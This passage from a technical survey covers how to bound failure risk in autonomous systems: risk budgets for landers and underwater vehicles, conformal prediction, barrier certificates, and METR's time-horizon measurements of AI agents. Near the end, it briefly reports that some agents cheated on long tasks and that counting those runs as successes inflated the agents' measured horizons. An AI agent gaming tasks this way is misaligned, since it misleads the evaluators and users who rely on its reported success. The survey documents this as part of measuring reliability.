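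A direct count is valid only if the parts ran together. Results from separate tests can look identical to results from joint runs in a data file, so the tool from Bhardwaj and colleagues uses the linear program unless the user confirms that the whole system ran. Even a valid bound applies only to the tested mix of missions and model versions, so replacing a model requires new tests.

Once the system is in use, engineers can monitor it with the sequential probability ratio test and check the result after every mission. If they test a success rate of 90% against 80%, 26 successful missions in a row are enough to claim a rate above 80% with 95% confidence. The test allows any dependence between the agents' failures within a mission.

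Dependence between missions can still make the result wrong. The test is reliable only if a system that should fail has at most an 80% chance of success in each mission, whatever happened in earlier missions. Suppose a system succeeds at every mission on three days out of four and fails every mission on the fourth, perhaps because a database is down. Its success rate is 75%, but if testing starts on a good day, it passes after 26 missions.

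## Spacecraft landings and vehicle routes: dividing a fixed risk budget

The preceding cases work from the probabilities of the parts to a figure for the system, but mission planners often start with a risk budget Δ, the highest probability of failure they will accept for the whole mission, and decide how much of it each part may use. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) describes how ground operators did this for two Mars rovers. Before the spacecraft entered the atmosphere, the operators checked that the probability of a safe landing was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, so the budgets were 9% and 4%.

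By the union bound, a mission stays within its budget if the shares of all its steps, obstacles and modules add up to at most Δ. Equal shares are the simplest choice and are safe, but they waste risk on steps that don't need it.

### One tight step

Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, explain the waste with the example of a racing car. To keep the probability of a crash below a limit, the driver leaves a safety margin along the walls. Narrowing that margin shortens the route at a corner but hardly at all on a straight, so a good driver takes most of the permitted risk at the corners.

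Suppose an underwater vehicle crosses a ridge in three steps with a collision risk budget of 0.03. At each step its height is normally distributed around the planned height, with a standard deviation of 10 m. An equal split allows a collision probability of 0.01 per step, so the planned height must be 2.33 standard deviations, or 23.3 m, above the top of the ridge, as in the calculation for the aircraft's batteries.

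The seafloor limits how low the vehicle can go only at the middle step. At the other two steps the seafloor is lower and the vehicle has 30.9 m of clearance, so its collision probability at each is 0.001. Allotting 0.001 to each of those steps leaves 0.028 for the middle one. The margin required there falls to 1.91 standard deviations, so the vehicle can pass 4.2 m lower on the same total budget.

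### Iterative risk allocation

Ono and Williams automate this reasoning with an algorithm called iterative risk allocation:

1. Give each of the T steps the same share, Δ/T.
2. Convert the shares into margins and find the best path that respects them. This is an ordinary planning problem with no random variables in it.
3. Find the steps where the path does not touch the margin. The real risk r at such a step is below its share δ, so reduce the share to αδ + (1 − α)r, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
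4. Divide the risk this frees equally among the steps where the path does touch the margin.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the path stops improving.

With α = 0.3, and if the clearance at the outer steps stays the same, the ridge example develops like this:

| Round | Share of each outer step | Share of the middle step | Margin at the middle step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 2.33 |
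| 1 | 0.0037 | 0.0226 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.0018 | 0.0264 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0275 | 1.92 |
| Limit | 0.0010 | 0.0280 | 1.91 |

No round can make the plan worse. Step 3 widens only margins that the path does not touch, and never far enough to reach the path, so the current path remains available. Step 4 narrows the other margins, which can only add new paths.

The algorithm can still stop short of the best division. In a later paper, *Iterative Risk Allocation*, Ono and Williams proved that choosing the shares is a convex problem if the system is linear, the noise is normal, the cost is convex and the budget is at most 0.5. Every local optimum of a convex problem is also a global one, so a standard method can in theory find the best division. They ran that method for 300 rounds on 237 random problems. It took at least 80 times as long as iterative risk allocation, and its plans were slightly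 worse on average.

They also planned a dive for a real vehicle design over the mapped seafloor of Monterey Bay. The vehicle had to stay as close to the bottom as possible for 20 steps, with a budget of 5%:

| Method | Average altitude | Simulated failure probability | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | 99.3 m | below 0.001% | 1.9 s |
| Iterative risk allocation | 55.2 m | 3.7% | 4.1 s |
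| Particle control | 51.1 m | 8.5% | 481 s |

Ellipsoidal relaxation gives every step the same risk, but it also uses a much looser bound than the union bound, so the better division can explain only part of the 44% lower altitude. Under the union bound, an equal split of 5% over 20 steps would need a margin of 2.81 standard deviations, as it did for the aircraft's batteries. The ellipsoidal path touches its margin at a few points and still fails in fewer than one run in 100,000, so its margin there must be at least 4.26. Even a step that received the entire 5% would need 1.64. The better division can therefore explain at most 1.17 of a possible margin reduction of 2.62 or more, and the looser bound explains the rest. Neither of the 2008 papers directly compares its method with an equal split under the union bound.

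Later researchers applied the idea to other planning problems. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) uses a similar two-stage algorithm to control how far a system's state spreads. Earlier methods for this problem had fixed the shares of risk in advance. *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tatonnement* uses a market-based version to divide one risk budget among several vehicles.

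### A price for risk on Mars

Ono and colleagues use dynamic programming instead of assigning each step a share of the risk budget. Dynamic programming works backwards from the end of a mission to find the best action for every possible state. They add a penalty λ for each failure to the quantity being minimized. The algorithm raises λ if the resulting plan exceeds the risk budget and lowers it if the plan has risk to spare, which usually takes 10 to 30 attempts. Because the same penalty applies at every step, the plan takes a risk only where the benefit justifies it. Tech Briefs notes that an arbitrary penalty cannot bound the failure probability, which is why the algorithm has to search for λ.

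The main test is a simulated Mars landing on real terrain, covering 2 km by 2 km at 1 m resolution. The lander can correct its course in three stages. Entry can move the predicted landing point by up to 3 km, powered descent by up to 20 m, and final hazard avoidance by up to 6 m. The corrections have random errors with three-sigma ranges of 500 m, 10 m and 2 m respectively. Landing on a rock or a steep slope counts as a failure. The quantity to minimize is the distance the rover must then drive to visit its scientific targets.

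| Risk budget | Computed risk | Best place to aim for | Expected drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | Near target D | 637.8 m |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | Near target E | 644.8 m |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | Near target E | 645.5 m |

Reducing the budget by a factor of 100 adds less than 8 m of driving on this terrain. With a budget of 0.1%, the plan uses only a sixth of the allowed risk, because target D is too dangerous for this budget, target E is much safer than it requires, and the algorithm found nothing in between. Ono and colleagues do not compare their plans with an equal split, so these figures show the effect of a smaller budget but not the benefit of dividing it well.

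The budget limits the average risk over all the ways the descent can go. A lander that has drifted over rocks may therefore proceed with a final risk far above 1%, if such cases are rare enough.

### Margins from past errors

These planners require a known error distribution, but nobody knows the distribution for a neural network that predicts where pedestrians will walk. Conformal prediction instead uses a sample of the network's past errors on data it was not trained on, called calibration data.

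Suppose an engineer has 99 past errors and sorts them by size. If the next error comes from the same distribution and is independent of the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. With probability 95%, it is therefore no larger than the 95th smallest past error. A circle of that radius around the predicted position is a 95% prediction region, however bad the network is. (A bad network just gets a large circle.) In general, for k past errors and a permitted failure probability δ, the radius is the p-th smallest error, where

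p = (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

If p exceeds k, the region is infinite, so δ = 0.05 requires at least 19 past errors.

A planner needs regions for many future steps. The errors within one walk are related, so each calibration example has to be a whole trajectory. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) build a separate region for each of T steps and allow each region to fail with probability δ/T. By the union bound, all the regions hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The planner then keeps the vehicle outside every region. The guarantee holds only if pedestrians behave as they did in the calibration data, whatever the vehicle does.

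For 20 steps and a target of 95%, the regions contained the whole trajectory in 498 of 500 test cases, or 99.6%. The regions were valid, but larger than the target required.

The equal split also needs at least T/δ − 1 calibration trajectories for finite regions, which is 399 for 20 steps and 1,199 for 60. In a second test, Lindemann and colleagues simulated a car driving through a junction for 60 steps, with 1,500 calibration trajectories. Dividing the budget by 60 would have set each region by the single largest error. They divided it by 30 instead, so the union bound guarantees only 90% for the full drive. They also used the smallest region found at any starting time for each look-ahead distance, and let the planner relax its safety constraint when it had no other solution, neither of which the theorem covers. The car violated the safety distance in one of 100 runs, which is encouraging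 but doesn't test the 95% guarantee as they proved it.

The bound on total risk can also grow with the number of obstacles. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) splits δ equally over the steps for each obstacle. With four obstacles and δ = 0.05, the union bound on the probability that any region fails is then 20%. Lindemann and colleagues avoid this by using the largest error over all pedestrians as the score for each step.

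### One score for a whole trajectory

The same trick works for time. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, give each trajectory a single score,

R = max(α₁R₁, …, α_T R_T),

where R_t is the prediction error at step t and α_t is a weight. Conformal prediction then finds a limit C that a new trajectory's score exceeds with probability at most δ. If R is at most C, every error R_t is at most C/α_t, so these are the radii for all the steps. There is one event to bound and hence nothing to split. For a target of 95%, 19 calibration trajectories are enough for finite regions, however many steps there are.

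The weights still matter because errors usually grow with time, and equal weights would give the first step the same large circle as the last. Cleaveland and colleagues optimise the weights on one set of trajectories and compute C on another, because scores from the first set would look better than scores from new trajectories.

They compared the method with the equal split in 100 trials on each of two problems, with a target of 95%:

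| Problem | Steps | Covered by equal split | Covered by single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians' positions | 20 | 99.45% | 95.58% |
| Altitude of an F16 fighter jet | 25 | 99.3% | 95.3% |

The single score produced smaller regions in both cases. The reduction was larger for the pedestrians because their errors have a longer tail, so moving from the 95th percentile to the 99.75th enlarges their regions more.

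The 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With about 600 trajectories, the actual coverage of one set of regions will usually be between 93% and 97%. A contract with a separate confidence level requires a slightly larger region.

More recent methods mostly refine the score. In *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error*, Pang and Margellos (2025) subtract an offset from each step's error instead of multiplying it by a weight. The offsets come from an optimisation that excludes 5% of the calibration trajectories, chosen to minimise the average radius of the circles around the rest. Their regions were 14% to 17% smaller than those of the best earlier method they tested, and the optimisation ran at least 14 times faster. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses the weights from Cleaveland and colleagues to control systems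 whose dynamics are unknown. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) extends the regions to the moments between measurements, given a known limit on the object's speed.

Coverage of whole trajectories can still vary between situations. In one simulation from *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026), equal-split regions covered about 92% of trajectories overall but only 68% in one part of the input space. Calibrating on similar past cases made the coverage more even.

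### What overlapping failures cost

The union bound counts a trajectory once for every step at which it fails. This matters little when failures are independent, but a pedestrian who turns unexpectedly stays off the predicted path for several steps, so the bound can count the same trajectory several times.

For the pedestrians, we can estimate how much of the 5% budget the equal split wasted. With roughly 600 calibration trajectories, it sets each radius at the largest calibration error. A new error exceeds that radius with a probability of about 0.16%, which adds up to 3.2% over 20 steps. Rounding lost the other 1.8 percentage points. Trajectories left their regions in 0.55% of cases, so overlap wasted about 2.7 points, more than half the budget. The ratio of 3.2 to 0.55 implies that a trajectory that left its regions did so at about six steps on average. By comparison, the single score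 used 4.4 of the 5 points.

Good risk allocation reduces this waste even without a new score. If all the failures in the ridge example occur in the same runs, the equal split has a real failure probability of 0.01 and wastes two thirds of its budget. Assigning 0.028 to the middle step makes the real failure probability 0.028, which uses nearly all of the budget, because the other steps have little risk to overlap with it. The Monterey Bay plan concentrated risk at critical places, such as the top of an underwater mountain, and the vehicle used 3.7 of its 5 points of risk.

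Ono and colleagues found less overlap between failures in a route-planning test. For a risk budget of 10%, their computed bound on the probability of failure was 8.70%, and the failure rate in 10,000 simulations was 8.05%. Their plan corrects the vehicle's course after every step, which probably stops one failure from leading to more. At budgets of 1% and 0.1%, the gaps between the bound and the simulated rate were within sampling error.

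Particle control also works with whole trajectories. It samples possible disturbances and looks for a plan that fails under few enough of them. In Monterey Bay it used only 20 samples, so the optimiser could fit the plan to those particular disturbances. This helps to explain why the real failure probability of 8.5% was well over budget. Cleaveland and colleagues avoid this overfitting by calibrating on separate data.

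### Shares for sensing, planning and control

Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, divides a budget among modules or steps by applying the union bound to both their violation probabilities and confidence levels.

Suppose a top-level contract allows a car to fail in 1% of trips. If the engineers have proved the planner correct, it needs no share of that 1%. The brakes might get 0.2%, which leaves 0.8% for perception. If tests then show that the perception network's estimates are off by more than 2 m in 2% of trips, no division of the budget can satisfy the contract, because perception alone exceeds the total.

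The engineers can still change what the network has to guarantee. If its errors exceed 5 m in only 0.7% of trips, they can give it a contract for 5 m and have the planner brake whenever the estimated gap is below 35 m instead of 32 m, though the car will then brake more often when it doesn't need to. They can also restrict the car to clearer weather, which rules out some trips, or add a second sensor, if they can show that the two rarely fail together. If none of this is enough, the contract is infeasible. The Mars algorithm checks for this at the start by computing the lowest risk that any plan can achieve. A team that assigns shares to modules on paper may discover the problem only after training and testing the network.

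Testing costs are another reason for unequal shares. The number of failure-free runs needed to verify a share of ε is proportional to 1/ε, so the total cost is lowest when each module's share is proportional to the square root of its cost per run. For example, if a perception test costs 100 times as much as a brake test and the two modules divide a budget of 1.1%, giving perception 1% and braking 0.1% makes verification cost 40% less than dividing the budget equally, assuming that no test run fails.

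Splitting a budget over both modules and steps soon leaves very small shares. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for monitoring the risks of AI systems, divides δ equally over three components and T steps, but notes that this is not necessarily efficient. For δ = 0.05 and T = 20, each share is 0.083%. The method relies on estimated probabilities, and no policy can meet the constraint if their calibration error exceeds this share. Conformal regions with such shares would need at least 1,199 calibration trajectories, but 59 would be enough if each component had one limit of 1.67% for the whole trajectory.

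## Long operation: how small risks at each step add up

A perception module that runs ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If each step violates the contract with probability 10⁻⁴, the union bound on the probability of at least one violation reaches 1 after about 17 minutes and gives no information after that. Assuming the steps are independent hardly helps, since the probability of at least one violation in the hour is still 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)^36,000, or about 0.97. If the union bound is used to keep the hourly probability below 10⁻³, and that limit is divided equally among the steps, each step's violation probability must be below about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸.

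Testing single steps instead of whole hours doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of a violation per step is at most 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ takes about 108 million independent steps without a violation. At ten steps a second, that is 3,000 hours, the same as a direct test of the hourly limit. A tighter bound for a long run requires knowing how the system moves between steps, for instance whether it returns to a safe position after an error.

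### Summaries of a stretch of taxiing

Watson and colleagues use such knowledge for an aircraft that TaxiNet steers through changing light. Because TaxiNet is much less accurate on dark images than on bright ones, they build a separate table of perception errors for each lighting condition and a Markov chain from each table. A scenario is one condition lasting a fixed time, here 20 steps. An aircraft that leaves the taxiway or turns too far counts as failed for the rest of the run.

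The summary of a scenario is a pair (A, b). For each starting state, b gives the probability that the aircraft fails during the scenario, and the matrix A gives the probability that it survives and ends in each possible state. Their small example has two states:

| Start | Ends in state 1 | Ends in state 2 | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| State 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

A system that goes through two scenarios fails in the first, or survives it and fails in the second from wherever it has ended up. The combined summary is therefore

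(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂).

If the example scenario happens twice, a system that starts in state 1 fails with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. For the aircraft, computing the summaries took 80 seconds, and combining them takes almost no time. PRISM took 482 seconds for a single sequence of 64 bright scenarios.

These are the worst-case failure probabilities over 40 steps for an aircraft that starts centred and straight in at least 90% of runs:

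| Light | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table's figure is ten times too high for a bright taxiway and only a little more than half the correct figure for a dark one. Failures are also slightly more common when the dark stretch comes first, probably because aircraft that get through it often start the bright stretch near the edge. When the whole taxiway is bright, an aircraft that starts on the far right fails in up to 21.5% of runs.

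### A bound for any order of conditions

Nobody knows in advance how often clouds will cover the sun. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a condition φ on the aircraft's starting position, or more exactly on the probabilities of its possible starting states. Whichever scenario comes next, an aircraft that satisfies φ must fail with probability at most ε, and the runs that survive must satisfy φ again. Their acceleration rule then bounds the probability of failure during k scenarios, in any order, by

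1 − (1 − ε)^k.

The rule holds because at least a fraction 1 − ε of runs survive the first scenario, and these survivors satisfy φ, so at least a fraction 1 − ε of them survive the second, and so on. Each fraction is of the runs that have survived so far, so the proof doesn't assume independence.

In the small example, let φ require that neither state has a starting probability above 0.7. The worst permitted start has probability 0.7 for state 1, which gives ε = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. Watson and colleagues state 0.15, but their numbers give 0.17. Among the survivors, 58% are in state 1, so φ still holds. The rule gives a failure probability of 31.1% over two scenarios, and the exact figure from that start is 30.1%.

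To find φ for the aircraft, they pick a value of ε and let φ permit every start from which each scenario fails with probability at most ε. A solver then checks whether the survivors satisfy φ. If the check doesn't pass, a higher ε may work. In bright light alone, ε = 0.01 passes. With dark scenarios included, values from 0.27 to 0.30 don't pass because the survivors of a dark stretch are too badly placed, but 0.306 passes for any mix of light and dark.

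| Scenarios | Steps | Bound, bright only | Bound, any mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.0% | 30.6% |
| 2 | 40 | 2.0% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 100 | 4.9% | 83.9% |
| 10 | 200 | 9.6% | 97.4% |

(The 51.8% can be lower than the 55.1% for two dark scenarios because φ excludes some of the starts behind that figure.)

Watson and colleagues also simulated a small racing car that senses the walls by lidar and estimates its position with a neural network. The scenarios are left turns, right turns and straights. The car fails if it hits the edge of the track or takes more than 30 steps to complete a segment.

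| Segments allowed | Bound per segment | Bound for four segments | Highest exact figure reported, good start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right and straight | 74% | 99.5% | 51.4% |
| Right and straight | 13% | 43% | 6.9% |
| Straight | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bounds are loose, partly because they cover more tracks and worse starts than the exact figures. They still show that the car needs better perception or control before it meets a left turn, though it could perhaps race on a clockwise loop. Watson and colleagues say the high probabilities should be treated with caution because both models are coarse.

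The rule covers every order of conditions that does not depend on where the aircraft goes. If a building shades one edge of the taxiway, darkness comes exactly when the aircraft has drifted towards that edge. The average over all survivors, which φ limits, then understates the danger. Engineers could handle this by including the shadow in the state.

### Recovery and clusters of errors

The calculation at ten steps a second treats every perception error as a failure. Many controllers can correct a single error at the next step, so suppose that the car fails only after two errors in a row. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per step, the probability of failure within an hour is about 36,000 × 10⁻⁸, or 0.036%, so the network that was far from meeting the limit of 10⁻³ now meets it.

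Clustered errors undo much of this. Suppose the overall rate is still 10⁻⁴, but half of all errors are followed by another at the next step. Errors then come in bursts that average two steps. About 1.8 bursts occur per hour, and half of them last at least two steps.

| The car fails after | Independent errors | Clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| One error | 97% | 83% |
| Two errors in a row | 0.036% | 59% |

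Clustering lowers the risk if any error is fatal, because the errors fall into fewer hours. If the controller can recover from single errors, clustering raises the risk by a factor of more than 1,600. An engineer who relies on recovery therefore has to measure how errors follow one another in continuous recordings, because a test set of separate images cannot show this.

### Barrier certificates

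Control engineers can bound the risk of a whole run with a barrier certificate. This is a function B that gives each state x a danger score with these properties:

- B(x) is at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From every safe state x, the expected score after one step is at most B(x) + c.

A system that starts at x₀ then becomes unsafe within T steps with probability at most

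B(x₀) + cT.

*Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) uses this bound, and Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, prove a more general one by induction. For the simple version, let pₙ(x) be the probability that a system at x is unsafe now or becomes so within n steps. The claim is that pₙ(x) ≤ B(x) + cn. For n = 0 it holds because p₀ is 1 in unsafe states, where B is at least 1, and 0 in safe ones. If it holds for n and x is safe, then, writing x′ for the next state,

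pₙ₊₁(x) = E[pₙ(x′)] ≤ E[B(x′)] + cn ≤ B(x) + c(n + 1).

If x is unsafe, pₙ₊₁(x) is 1, which is at most B(x).

How useful the bound is depends on the choice of B. Suppose a car's controller halves its offset d from the lane centre at every step, after which a normally distributed disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.1 m moves the car sideways. The car is unsafe if it is 1 m or more from the centre. With B(d) = d², the expected next score is d²/4 + 0.01, so c = 0.01 and the bound is vacuous after 100 steps, or ten seconds. With

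B(d) = e^(25(d² − 1)),

c is only 5.8 × 10⁻¹². A car that starts in the centre then leaves its lane within an hour with probability at most 2.1 × 10⁻⁷.

This second figure depends entirely on the far tail of the normal distribution. If a vision error also moves the car 2 m sideways once in 10,000 steps, the real failure probability for the hour is 0.97 again, and no valid barrier can give a smaller figure. The engineer has to know the distribution of the disturbances at every safe state, including states the system rarely visits, but for a neural network's errors this distribution is usually unknown.

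When c is 0, the score is a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. The bound B(x₀) then holds for a run of any length. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) applies to control systems. Few systems meet this condition. For a closed and bounded set of safe states, *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves that a system can stay safe forever with positive probability only if the set contains a part that the system never leaves once inside. The car in the lane has no such part, since a normally distributed disturbance can be arbitrarily large, so the car will eventually leave its lane, though perhaps not for a very long time. Chen and colleagues note that infinite-horizon safety is hard to achieve for most practical systems,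 which is why researchers turned to bounds for a limited time.

The model of the racing car on straight segments has such a part, so its bound is 0 for any distance. But the model's error probabilities come from about 1,000 simulated observations per state. An error that never occurred in those observations could still have a probability of 0.3%, and it would have up to 300 chances to occur over ten segments.

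Engineers can also train a neural network to serve as the barrier. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) warns that the condition on expected scores may then fail outside the training data. It proposes a monitor that checks the condition against the system's actual movements and limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole run. An alarm indicates that the safety bound is no longer justified, but it may come too late to prevent a failure.

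### A half-life for AI agents

Nobody has a list of states or a barrier function for language-model agents, but there are thousands of test runs on tasks of different lengths. METR, a research organisation, gives agents tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time.

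Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time. A task would then be a chain of small steps that must all succeed. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the probability of success on a task of length t is

2^(−t/T₅₀).

In Ord's model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord's model predicts 19 minutes at 80%, which is within the margin of error.

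Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter k:

2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k).

If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for humans. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted in February 2026 that the hazard is probably not constant and put the typical agent at about 0.6. The three values of k give these success rates:

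| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₅₀/100 | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.1% |
| T₅₀/10 | 93.3% | 84.0% | 74.4% |
| T₅₀ | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 × T₅₀ | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 × T₅₀ | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 × T₅₀ | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard makes an agent more likely to complete very long tasks but shortens the tasks it can complete with high reliability. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 99% horizon is about 10 minutes with a constant hazard and 37 seconds with a falling hazard (k = 0.6).

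### How firm the falling hazard is

Newer models also have shorter 80% horizons than a constant hazard predicts. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's estimates for six models released between November 2025 and April 2026. Their 80% horizons are between 0.10 and 0.23 times their 50% horizons, whereas Ord's constant-hazard model predicts 0.32 times. An early Claude Mythos Preview has the longest horizons, 17.4 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%, although METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

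A few failures on easy tasks can distort these ratios. When METR (2026) replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours, raising the ratio from 0.10 to more than 0.22. Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans also flatten the curve. After a rough correction for these errors, METR's Weibull fit for the same model gives a 50% horizon of 6 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 14 minutes, which corresponds to a k of about 0.66. The hazard still falls, but less steeply than the uncorrected ratio suggests.

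Cheating could make the hazard appear to fall when it doesn't. According to Metavert, METR judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50% horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement.

Even a real fall in the curve may come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks rather than from an agent becoming more reliable as it works, as Ord pointed out in 2025. Suppose that an agent has a constant hazard on each task, with a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 10 hours on the rest. Its success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks, a loss of 28% in the first hour. Between five-hour and six-hour tasks, the rate falls from 37% to 34%, a relative loss of only 9%, because almost all the remaining successes are on easy tasks.

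METR's results suggest that such differences are large. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. If each attempt were a separate coin toss, as few as six attempts at one task would all have the same result only 3% of the time. A contract for an agent could therefore guarantee much more if its assumption covered only the tasks the agent always completes, but someone would have to identify those tasks before the agent starts.

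The differences also affect what an 80% horizon means. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's figures describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, and that the horizon for 80% success over all tasks is about ten times shorter. METR's own correction for errors in human times instead lengthens the horizon by around 20%. The disagreement is larger at 99% success. Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's logistic curve does, although the two fit the data about equally well. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing such curves at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks, compared with the 228 METR has.

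### Mistakes within a run

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that agents' success rates often fall faster with task length than they would if steps were independent. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. Independence would imply 0.758⁴ = 33% for tasks four times as long, but it completed 22%. The paper attributes such gaps to errors that persist from step to step. That explanation is doubtful, since a positive correlation between the four quarters of a task would normally raise the chance that all of them succeed. Later parts of long tasks may simply be harder. Averaged over all ten models in the study, however, success fell more slowly than independence implies, from 76.3% to 50.5% rather than to 34%.

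In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in which people had marked the first mistake. Agents still completed the task in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake, so one wrong step often makes a run fail, but not always. Recovery by itself is consistent with a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failure at each step. If agents recovered from a fixed share of mistakes at every stage, they would fail less often, but doubling the length of the task would still square the success rate.

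Mistakes also cluster. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Multiplying average success rates per step would therefore misjudge a run's chance of success, much as it does for the car with bursts of errors. Recovery depended on the environment. Software agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered because it gave them detailed feedback, while agents operating a computer noticed more of theirs but stayed stuck.

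*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs. The fault typically entered 18% of the way through. With a constant hazard and a 50% success rate, the median would be 41%. The difference suggests that the hazard falls during a run, but agents also tend to keep going for longer after they go wrong, which makes the fault look earlier as a share of the run. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Returning the agent to its state before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

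## A guarantee taken to a new environment

The bounds for long runs and the error rates behind them apply only in the conditions where those rates were measured. A difference between those conditions and the ones in which the system runs is called a distribution shift. Such a shift can reduce accuracy, as dim light does for TaxiNet.

### Checking a second environment against the first model

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao, Mitra and Ruchkin verify a system in one environment and then compute how probable it is that a second environment still fits the verified model. Their main example is the mountain car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. The car has to gain momentum between two hills to reach the top of one of them. One neural network estimates the car's position from a noisy picture, and another chooses the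 throttle. The method has three steps:

1. Abstraction: they divide the car's positions and speeds into 1,008 tiles and collect 100 position estimates in each. They sort the errors into 11 ranges and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of each range. The result is an interval Markov decision process, like the model of the braking car by Cleaveland and colleagues.
2. Verification: PRISM finds the lowest probability of success that the intervals allow.
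3. Validation: they collect estimates in the second environment and compute the probability that its error rates lie inside the intervals.

The third step is Bayesian. Each tile starts with one imaginary observation in every error range, which amounts to a uniform prior. If the real counts are 0, 3, 7, 11 and 7 in the first five ranges and 0 in the others, the totals are 1, 4, 8, 12 and 8, and 1 in each of the others. These totals define a Dirichlet distribution over the tile's possible sets of error rates. The computer draws many sets from this distribution, and the share that fits inside the intervals is the tile's conformance confidence.

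The method therefore gives two nested guarantees:

- In the first environment, with confidence 1 − α, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β.
- In the second environment, with posterior probability 1 − γ, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β.

In the first, 1 − α is a frequentist confidence level, while in the second, 1 − γ is a Bayesian degree of belief and so depends on the prior. A smaller α widens the intervals, which makes it easier for a new environment to fit but lowers the guaranteed probability of safety.

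### The mountain car and a simpler test

With moderate image noise, PRISM gave a probability of at least 0.9991 that the car reaches the goal, at position 0.45, within 200 steps. This figure applies to two starting states in which the car is already moving towards the goal, one at position 0.2 with a speed of 0.07 per step and the other at 0.3 with a speed of 0.06. Under the benchmark's standard equations of motion, the car arrives from either state within four steps even at full reverse throttle, so the bound would hold with any vision network.

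Noise matters much more in the valley. For one picture of the car there, the position error was 0.01 without noise, 0.25 at the tested noise level and 0.58 at five times that level. The track is 1.8 long, and the model covers only errors of up to 0.5. The validation data for the mountain car came from 50 new episodes at the original noise level, so this experiment did not include a second environment.

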